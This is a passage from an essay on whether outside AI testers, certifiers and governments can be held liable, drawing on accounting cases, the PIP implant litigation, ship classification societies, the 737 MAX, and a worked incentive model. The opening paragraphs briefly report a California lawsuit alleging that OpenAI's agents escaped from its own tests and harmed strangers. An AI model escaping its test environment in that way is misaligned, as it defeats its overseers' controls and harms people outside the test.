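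California wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations, the two defendants would together owe $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. The court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more.

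OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta had said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, as TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports. As of mid-November, no court had yet ruled on either claim.

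Outside testing plays only a small part in the public dispute. The opening paragraphs of the complaint do not mention outside evaluators. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that OpenAI points to an independent report it commissioned and published after the attack. Such a report may support OpenAI's claim that it has been open about what happened, but it is weaker evidence that the company was careful beforehand. METR's inquiry also did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

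Even Ball's safe harbour would probably not have blocked this suit. The agents escaped from OpenAI's own tests, so no customer had misused a model, and the unfair competition claim rests on a statute. Ball says OpenAI should face liability in almost the same case, where one of its models escapes from a test and harms strangers. His safe harbour could matter much more in Florida, where it might block negligence claims over a gunman's alleged use of ChatGPT.

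Other plaintiffs have also sued under laws on business conduct. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, report that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe despite design choices that endangered children and other vulnerable users. Four days before California sued, four advocacy groups filed a *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Suits like these may make it risky for a developer to advertise that it passed a test. If Alder tells customers that outsiders found Alder-3 safe, when they had tested only a few of its safeguards, plaintiffs could use the advertisement as evidence against Alder.

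California accuses OpenAI of answering the state's subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. The state's November recommendations came out the same week as the suit, according to CalMatters. If legislators adopt them, the attorney general could start a future case with a tester's report from before the accident and would depend less on the developer's account of what it knew.

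## When testers and governments are liable

If Alder goes bankrupt, or a safe harbour protects it, people injured through Alder-3 may try to sue the tester that examined the model or the government that relied on that tester. A claim against the tester rests on gatekeeper liability. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they could have prevented but that others committed and mainly profited from. His examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. An accountant who refuses to sign a false balance sheet may stop the fraud, because banks are unlikely to lend without the signature.

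An AI tester can block a release only if someone needs its approval. It is fully a gatekeeper if the law forbids a developer to release a model that hasn't passed its tests. If the tester is only an adviser, it would be odd to hold it liable for a release it had warned against. But an adviser can still do harm by giving false reassurance, for example after missing a weakness that careful testing would have found.

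### Whether reputation is enough

Partnoy (2004), in *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, disagrees with legal scholars who argue that gatekeepers will be careful without any threat of liability because their business depends on their reputation. Like Bolton and colleagues in their model of credit ratings, he expects a firm to use up its reputation when that is profitable.

Partnoy was replying to another law professor, John Coffee, who defines gatekeepers more narrowly than most scholars, as intermediaries who lend their reputation to investors by verifying or certifying something. Both want strict liability for gatekeepers such as auditors, partly because it costs a lot to establish in court how careful someone was. But they disagree about how much a gatekeeper should pay. Coffee would cap the amount at a multiple, for instance ten times, of the gatekeeper's highest recent annual revenue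 from the client. Partnoy prefers a percentage of the client's liability. In his scheme, first set out in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers* (2001), the gatekeeper agrees to a percentage above a legal minimum and discloses it. A hospital could then compare a tester that accepts 10 percent of the liability for Alder-3 with one that accepts 2 percent for a rival model.

Coffee objected that the few large audit firms would all stay close to the minimum, and that managers might prefer a gatekeeper with little to lose because it would be easier to win over. Partnoy considers the second objection serious, so he wants a minimum. Both objections apply to AI, where there are few testers and developers can choose among them.

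*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) describes other well-known flaws. Gatekeepers may care more about escaping liability than about preventing wrongdoing, and several often work on the same transaction. A tester that fears lawsuits might add ten pages of disclaimers to its report instead of spending another week attacking the model. If three testers examine Alder-3, each may assume that another has covered the hardest risk.

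### What a tester owes to strangers

Alder can sue its tester if it breaks their contract. A patient injured by bad advice from Alder-3 usually has no contract with the tester, so she has to show that the tester owed her a duty of care. American courts have taken both narrow and wide views of this duty.

Judge Benjamin Cardozo's opinion in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), written for New York's highest court, is the classic statement of the narrow view. The accounting firm Touche, Niven had certified that a rubber importer was worth about $1.07 million when it was insolvent. An employee of the importer had entered $706,843 of fictitious sales in the ledger. The accountants included the figure in their total, and a jury could find that they never looked at the 17 false invoices behind it. They had given the importer 32 certified copies of the balance sheet, knowing that it would show them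 to banks and other creditors. One lender, Ultramares, relied on a copy, lost money when the importer collapsed, and won a jury verdict of $187,576 for negligence.

Cardozo agreed that a jury could find the audit careless but set the verdict aside. He reasoned that if accountants owed a duty of care to everyone who might read their certificate, a single slip could expose them to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He contrasted this with an earlier case in which a seller of beans had asked public weighers to certify the weight and give the buyer a copy. The weighers owed the buyer a duty because informing the buyer was the whole purpose of the job.

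Cardozo still ordered a new trial on the fraud claim against the accountants, because they had certified as a fact that the balance sheet matched the books, and a jury might find that they had no idea whether it did. An expert's opinion can also amount to fraud if its grounds are so flimsy that the expert cannot have believed it.

A California appeal court took a wider view in Judge Ault's opinion in *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969). A woman bought shoes that carried the seal of Good Housekeeping, a magazine published by Hearst. She said she slipped on her vinyl kitchen floor the same day and was badly hurt. She claimed that the shoes were dangerously slippery and that Hearst had tested them carelessly or not at all. The court held that Hearst had to take ordinary care in awarding the seal, even though it had no contract with her, because it had been paid for a seal meant to persuade people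 to buy.

Hearst argued that calling the shoes "good ones" was only an opinion. The court held that Hearst could be liable even for a careless opinion, because it had presented itself as a disinterested expert. The seal's promise of a refund or replacement did not limit what Hearst might owe for an injury. But the court rejected strict liability, because Hearst had at most claimed to test samples, and any individual pair might have a manufacturing fault. The ruling only allowed the woman to pursue her claim, and she still had to prove that the shoes were defective and that Hearst had been careless.

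Later decisions have limited *Hanberry*. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal called it the only reported decision in the state to hold a publisher liable for a product advertised in its magazine. The law firm Severson & Werson describes a later case about an allegedly false certificate of humane treatment for chicken, in which the plaintiff could not rely on *Hanberry* because nobody had been physically injured.

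The type of harm helps reconcile the two duties. Ultramares lost money, while Hanberry was physically injured, and courts are generally more willing to protect strangers from physical injury than from financial loss. The rule Ault applied also covers people a careless speaker should expect to endanger when someone else relies on the false information. A patient might therefore have a claim if her hospital relied on the tester's report, even if she never saw it.

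### How much of the loss a tester must bear

If a court does find the tester liable, its incentive to be careful depends on how much it has to pay. Suppose thorough testing of Alder-3 costs the tester $3 million and leaves a 1 percent chance of an accident that costs other people $1 billion. Shortcuts save the tester $1 million but raise the chance to 3 percent, which adds $20 million to the expected harm. A tester that pays a share *s* of any loss prefers thorough work when

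0.02 × *s* × $1 billion > $1 million, that is, when *s* > 5%.

The tester also has to charge enough to cover the damages it expects to pay. In millions of dollars, the lowest fee that covers its costs is 3 + 10*s* for thorough work and 2 + 30*s* for work with shortcuts.

| Share of the loss the tester bears | Payment after an accident | Lowest fee, thorough work | Lowest fee, shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
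| 2% | $20 million | $3.2 million | $2.6 million |
| 5% | $50 million | $3.5 million | $3.5 million |
| 10% | $100 million | $4 million | $5 million |
| 100% | $1 billion | $13 million | $32 million |

A careful tester can charge less than a careless one only if testers bear more than 5 percent of the liability. Full liability would increase that advantage, but it would also raise the price of thorough testing to $13 million, and Alder might then choose not to hire a tester if the law allowed it.

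A tester with assets of $20 million can pay only 2 percent of the loss, whatever a court orders. Shortcuts then raise its expected damages by $400,000 but save it $1 million, so it will take them. Liability would deter shortcuts only if the tester had more than $50 million to lose. METR's recent funding commitments of about $71 million exceed that amount, but donors gave the money for research and might object to spending it on damages.

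These figures assume that liability is strict and that every accident leads to a successful claim. If only half do, the tester's share must exceed 10 percent. Under a negligence rule with perfect courts, a thorough tester would never pay damages, so it could charge as little as $3 million. If courts wrongly blamed thorough testers after half of all accidents, a thorough tester with a 5 percent share would have to charge at least $3.25 million.

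The $50 million threshold does not depend on the size of the disaster. If the accident cost $1 trillion, the threat of losing slightly more than $50 million would still make these shortcuts unprofitable, although the victims would recover almost none of their losses from the tester. The threshold depends heavily on how likely the accident is. If shortcuts raised the chance of a disaster by only 0.01 percentage points, the tester would need more than $10 billion at stake to be deterred. Liability therefore gives testers, even those owned by an extremely rich company, a weak incentive to look for the rarest dangers.

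### Caps, insurance, fines and licences

A legislature could cap a tester's damages to keep fees affordable. Coffee's cap of ten times the revenue from the client would come to $35 million if Alder bought one evaluation a year for $3.5 million. That is too low to make the tester careful, since the multiple would have to exceed about 14. If Alder bought four evaluations a year, the same cap would be $140 million. A cap based on revenue thus raises a tester's potential liability as it depends more on one developer and has more reason to be lenient. But a $140 million cap adds little deterrence if the tester has only $20 million in assets.

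Compulsory insurance would ensure there was money to pay claims, but it could make the tester less careful. An insurer that covers $50 million expects to pay $500,000 for a thorough tester and $1.5 million for one that takes shortcuts. Charging the careless tester an extra $1 million would cancel out the saving from shortcuts, but the insurer can do this only if it can tell the two apart. Otherwise, both pay the same premium and shortcuts remain profitable. The insurer would therefore have to read test records and perhaps repeat some tests, as it would if it chose the tester itself.

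The government can also punish testers' shortcuts before an accident happens. If a tester's licence is worth $15 million in future profit, the threat of losing it makes thorough work worthwhile when officials have more than about a 7 percent chance of discovering shortcuts. Fines work the same way, up to the value of what the tester owns. Vigilant incentives also depend on officials discovering bad work. Officials might hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three testers could examine biological risks. They could more credibly threaten to suspend a tester from one kind of evaluation, or to have another organisation supervise its work for a year.

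Fines and licence revocations would not compensate people for a catastrophe, since fines usually go to the state and revoking a licence raises no money. To compensate victims, a legislature would also need to provide a compensation fund or government payments.

### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants around the world. To save money, it filled many of them with cheap industrial gel instead of the approved medical gel. EU law required an outside body to check PIP's quality system before the company could sell the implants in Europe, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a private German certifier. Germany had notified the European Commission that TÜV was competent for this work, which made it a "notified body". French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. PIP soon went bankrupt, so women who had received the implants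 sued TÜV and others.

Verbruggen and van Leeuwen report in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* that TÜV assessed PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit, and never physically inspected an implant. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, claimed €40,000, but an appeal court held that TÜV owed her no duty. The court reasoned that the assessment was meant to let the manufacturer sell its products, so TÜV had not been acting in the patients' interests.

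Germany's highest civil court asked the EU's top court for guidance. In its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), known as *Schmitt*, the EU court said that notified bodies are there to protect the people who end up using a device. They had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records, but they had to take all necessary steps if they had evidence that a device might break the rules. The court left national law to decide when a notified body that failed to do so must pay.

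The French courts took ten years to settle whether TÜV was liable. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV and its French sister company liable. The companies had paid €5.8 million to about 1,700 women by the time an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared them, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP*. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, overturned that decision in 2018 and sent the case to the Paris appeal court (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021). In a separate case in February 2021, the Aix-en-Provence court became the first appeal court to hold TÜV liable (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, 2021). The Paris court also held TÜV liable that May.

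The evidence against TÜV came from PIP's ordinary purchasing records. In 2004, PIP bought none of the approved gel but made about 20,000 implants, as many as in the previous three years combined. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write that PIP falsified invoices to make its medical gel purchases look normal. However, according to the Cour de cassation's ruling in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), the criminal investigation found that PIP had deleted its industrial gel purchases from the database but had not falsified the records of approved gel.

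TÜV argued that it had no duty to compare purchases with production unless it already had a warning sign. It added that the comparison was complicated, because auditors would have had to pick out one gel among many raw materials and allow for old stock. The court replied that the auditors had inspected the purchasing department, where the missing orders were an obvious anomaly. The anomaly justified a surprise visit, which would have exposed the fraud because PIP's staff hid the industrial gel only when they knew an audit was coming.

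The Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV was at fault but sent damages in this case back to an appeal court in Lyon. The Aix court had made TÜV pay for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. In a second ruling that day, *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), the Cour de cassation criticised the Paris court for starting TÜV's duty to make surprise visits only from September 2006, although the records had contained warning signs well before then.

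The second ruling also faulted the French sister company, whose auditors had played down the problems they found and grown steadily closer to PIP. It allowed claims from people outside the EU and claims for the anxiety of living with a suspect implant. More than 8,500 people and companies were parties to the first case alone. Cardozo had feared liability to such a large and uncertain group, but the women with implants had suffered bodily harm or faced the risk of it, and the law required the check to protect them. PIP's founder was convicted of defrauding TÜV, so a tester can be deceived by its client and still be liable for missing the deception.

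### Oil tankers and the 737 MAX

Ships have similar private inspectors, called classification societies, which shipowners pay to check a ship's structure against technical rules. Insurers and ports rely on their certificates, and many countries also authorise them to issue the certificates the law requires for ships flying the country's flag.

The Maltese-flagged tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany in December 1999 and polluted a long stretch of the French coast. Its Italian classification society, RINA, had recently renewed its certificate despite serious corrosion. French courts convicted RINA of causing pollution through carelessness and held it liable, along with the oil company Total and others, for about €200 million in damages. RINA argued that it should share Malta's immunity because it had acted on Malta's behalf. In 2012 the Cour de cassation upheld the conviction and ruled that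 RINA had given up any immunity by taking part in the proceedings. In another case against RINA, the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that a private classification society cannot claim a state's immunity for such work unless it is exercising public powers.

The *Prestige*, a Bahamian-flagged tanker, sank off Spain in 2002 after a classification society, the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), had certified it. Spain sued ABS in New York and lost. The trial judge held that ABS owed coastal states no duty of this kind. In 2012 the appeal court left that question open and ruled that Spain had too little evidence that ABS had been reckless. The arrangements for the two ships were similar, so the different outcomes depended mainly on the evidence and on how much fault the courts required.

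The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegated much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to employees whom Boeing appointed to act on the agency's behalf. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. The software contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, and in 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, to avoid prosecution.

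| Case | Who delegated the check | What the inspector had to check | Who paid the inspector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP | EU law, through a body notified by Germany | Quality system, design file and continued compliance | PIP | French courts held the certifier liable |
| *Erika* | Malta, for legally required certificates | Structure and condition of the ship | The shipowner | French courts convicted the society and held it liable |
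| *Prestige* | The Bahamas, for legally required certificates | Structure and condition of the ship | The shipowner | Spain lost its American suit against the society |
| 737 MAX | The FAA | Whether the design met safety rules | Boeing, as employer | Boeing paid; Congress changed the rules on delegation |

The inspected company paid the inspector in every case, so payment alone doesn't explain who was liable. The inspector's task matters more. TÜV's auditors could have found the gap in PIP's records with simple arithmetic, which made their failure easy to judge. The FAA had to understand new software that Boeing knew far better, and Boeing's staff withheld important facts. Auditing Alder's access records is similar to TÜV's task, while evaluating how Alder-3 behaves is closer to the FAA's. Courts will probably find it easier to judge whether an audit was careless than whether an evaluation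 was.

### When people can sue the state

Governments are generally immune from lawsuits unless they agree to allow them. In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the federal government for its employees' carelessness if a private person would be liable in similar circumstances. But the act excludes claims based on a "discretionary function", meaning a decision that is left to officials' judgment and involves considerations of public policy.

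The Supreme Court applied this exception to safety inspections in *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984). A lavatory fire on a Boeing 707 had killed 124 people in 1973. The airline and victims' families argued that the government had carelessly certified an aircraft whose lavatory waste bin did not meet fire safety rules. The regulator had left detailed checks to the manufacturer and made spot checks of its own. The court held that the exception protected this choice, because officials had to decide how to use limited staff. The exception also covered the employees who carried out the spot-check policy.

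In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a baby was almost completely paralysed by polio after taking an oral vaccine. His family claimed that one federal agency had licensed the vaccine without receiving test data that the law required, and that another had released a batch that failed safety standards. The Supreme Court let the case proceed. The exception does not protect officials who disobey a law or regulation that specifies exactly what they must do, because they have no choice to make.

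The two cases suggest how an American court might treat AI testing. If the Commerce Department's AI testing centre chose to examine one frontier model in five and skipped Alder-3, the government would probably be immune from suit under *Varig*. If Congress required an outside report before every release and an official approved Alder-3 without one, *Berkovitz* might allow a suit. Legislators can therefore make the government more answerable by writing precise duties, but an agency that fears lawsuits has a reason to ask for vague duties.

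Delegating testing makes it even harder to sue the federal government, because the act does not cover independent contractors' carelessness. If a federal agency hired a private tester and the tester made a mistake, an injured person would usually have to sue the tester. California law similarly protects public bodies from most claims over discretionary licensing decisions and careless inspections of other people's property. The state's Government Operations Agency would therefore probably not be liable for designating a bad IVO.

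French law is more open to claims against the state, but the women with PIP implants still lost. *L'AFSSAPS mise en cause dans l'affaire des prothèses PIP*, in Le Quotidien du Médecin, reports that a lower court found the medicines agency had failed to investigate properly between April and December 2009. In November 2020 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, ruled on two such claims. It accepted that a health regulator can be liable for ordinary carelessness but found none in this affair.

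Officials may still have to answer politically when nobody can sue them. A legislature can ask whether the government hired too few inspectors, which a court in a case like *Varig* will not consider. After the MAX crashes, Congress questioned the FAA's leaders and passed a law in 2020 that requires the agency to approve the company employees who act on its behalf and lets it penalise managers' interference with them. Such reforms can improve future checks, but they don't compensate people already hurt.

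Political accountability also depends on knowing who made the decision. After an accident with Alder-3, a minister could blame the tester, and the tester could reply that its contract covered only six of the ten main risks. To prevent this, a law could name the official who receives each report and require that official to give a written reason for taking no action. Legislators could then question the official even if immunity prevented a lawsuit.

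### What the precedents imply for AI testers

No court appears to have decided whether an AI tester owes a duty to people harmed by a model it examined. The rest of this section is therefore inferred from other industries, and the answer will differ between countries.

A tester's duty may depend on how Alder uses the tester's report. If the tester gives Alder a confidential report and Alder shows it to a bank, *Ultramares* suggests that the bank could not sue for ordinary carelessness. If the tester takes a fee and lets Alder print the tester's name on advertisements to hospitals, the tester's position is closer to Hearst's, and an injured patient in California might have a claim. State designation as an IVO could strengthen that claim because it presents the tester to buyers as having special expertise. A disclaimer in the tester's contract with Alder might not protect the tester, since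 the patient never agreed to it.

Someone injured in an attack planned with Alder-3 is unlikely to have relied on any seal. But many American courts also recognise a duty of care for anyone who takes on work they should know is necessary to protect others. The injured person must usually show that the careless work increased the danger, that whoever did it had taken over someone else's duty to the public, or that someone relied on it. If Alder cancelled its own biological tests because an outsider had promised to run them, a victim could argue that the tester had taken over Alder's duty. The rule can apply to unpaid work, so a nonprofit that refuses fees could still be liable.

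The PIP rulings suggest that a tester is most likely to be held liable when it ignores a contradiction in records it has already seen. Suppose Alder claims to log every serious safety incident, but its log shows none in a year when its number of users tripled. A tester that notices this and asks no questions would look much like TÜV's auditors. But most AI testers have no legal right to make a surprise visit or demand more records. If Alder refuses to explain the empty log, the tester can record the refusal, decline to give a favourable conclusion, and resign if Alder insists on one.

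Testers should also separate facts from opinions. "We made 300 attacks and none succeeded" is a statement of fact, and a tester that wrote this after making only 200 could face a fraud claim even under the narrow rule in *Ultramares*. "We consider the safeguard adequate" is an opinion, which carries less legal risk if the tester has honest and reasonable grounds for it. Complete records would help a careful tester defend itself, but they would also help an injured person prove that a tester was careless.

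Legislators could settle some of these questions before an accident. They could let physically injured people sue a tester for careless work and require testers to carry a minimum amount of insurance. They could also protect testers that kept full records and disclosed what they had been unable to check. Legislators would also have to specify what happens when Alder ignores a correct warning, because a tester that might have to pay for harm caused by Alder's decision would have good reason to refuse to test the most dangerous models.
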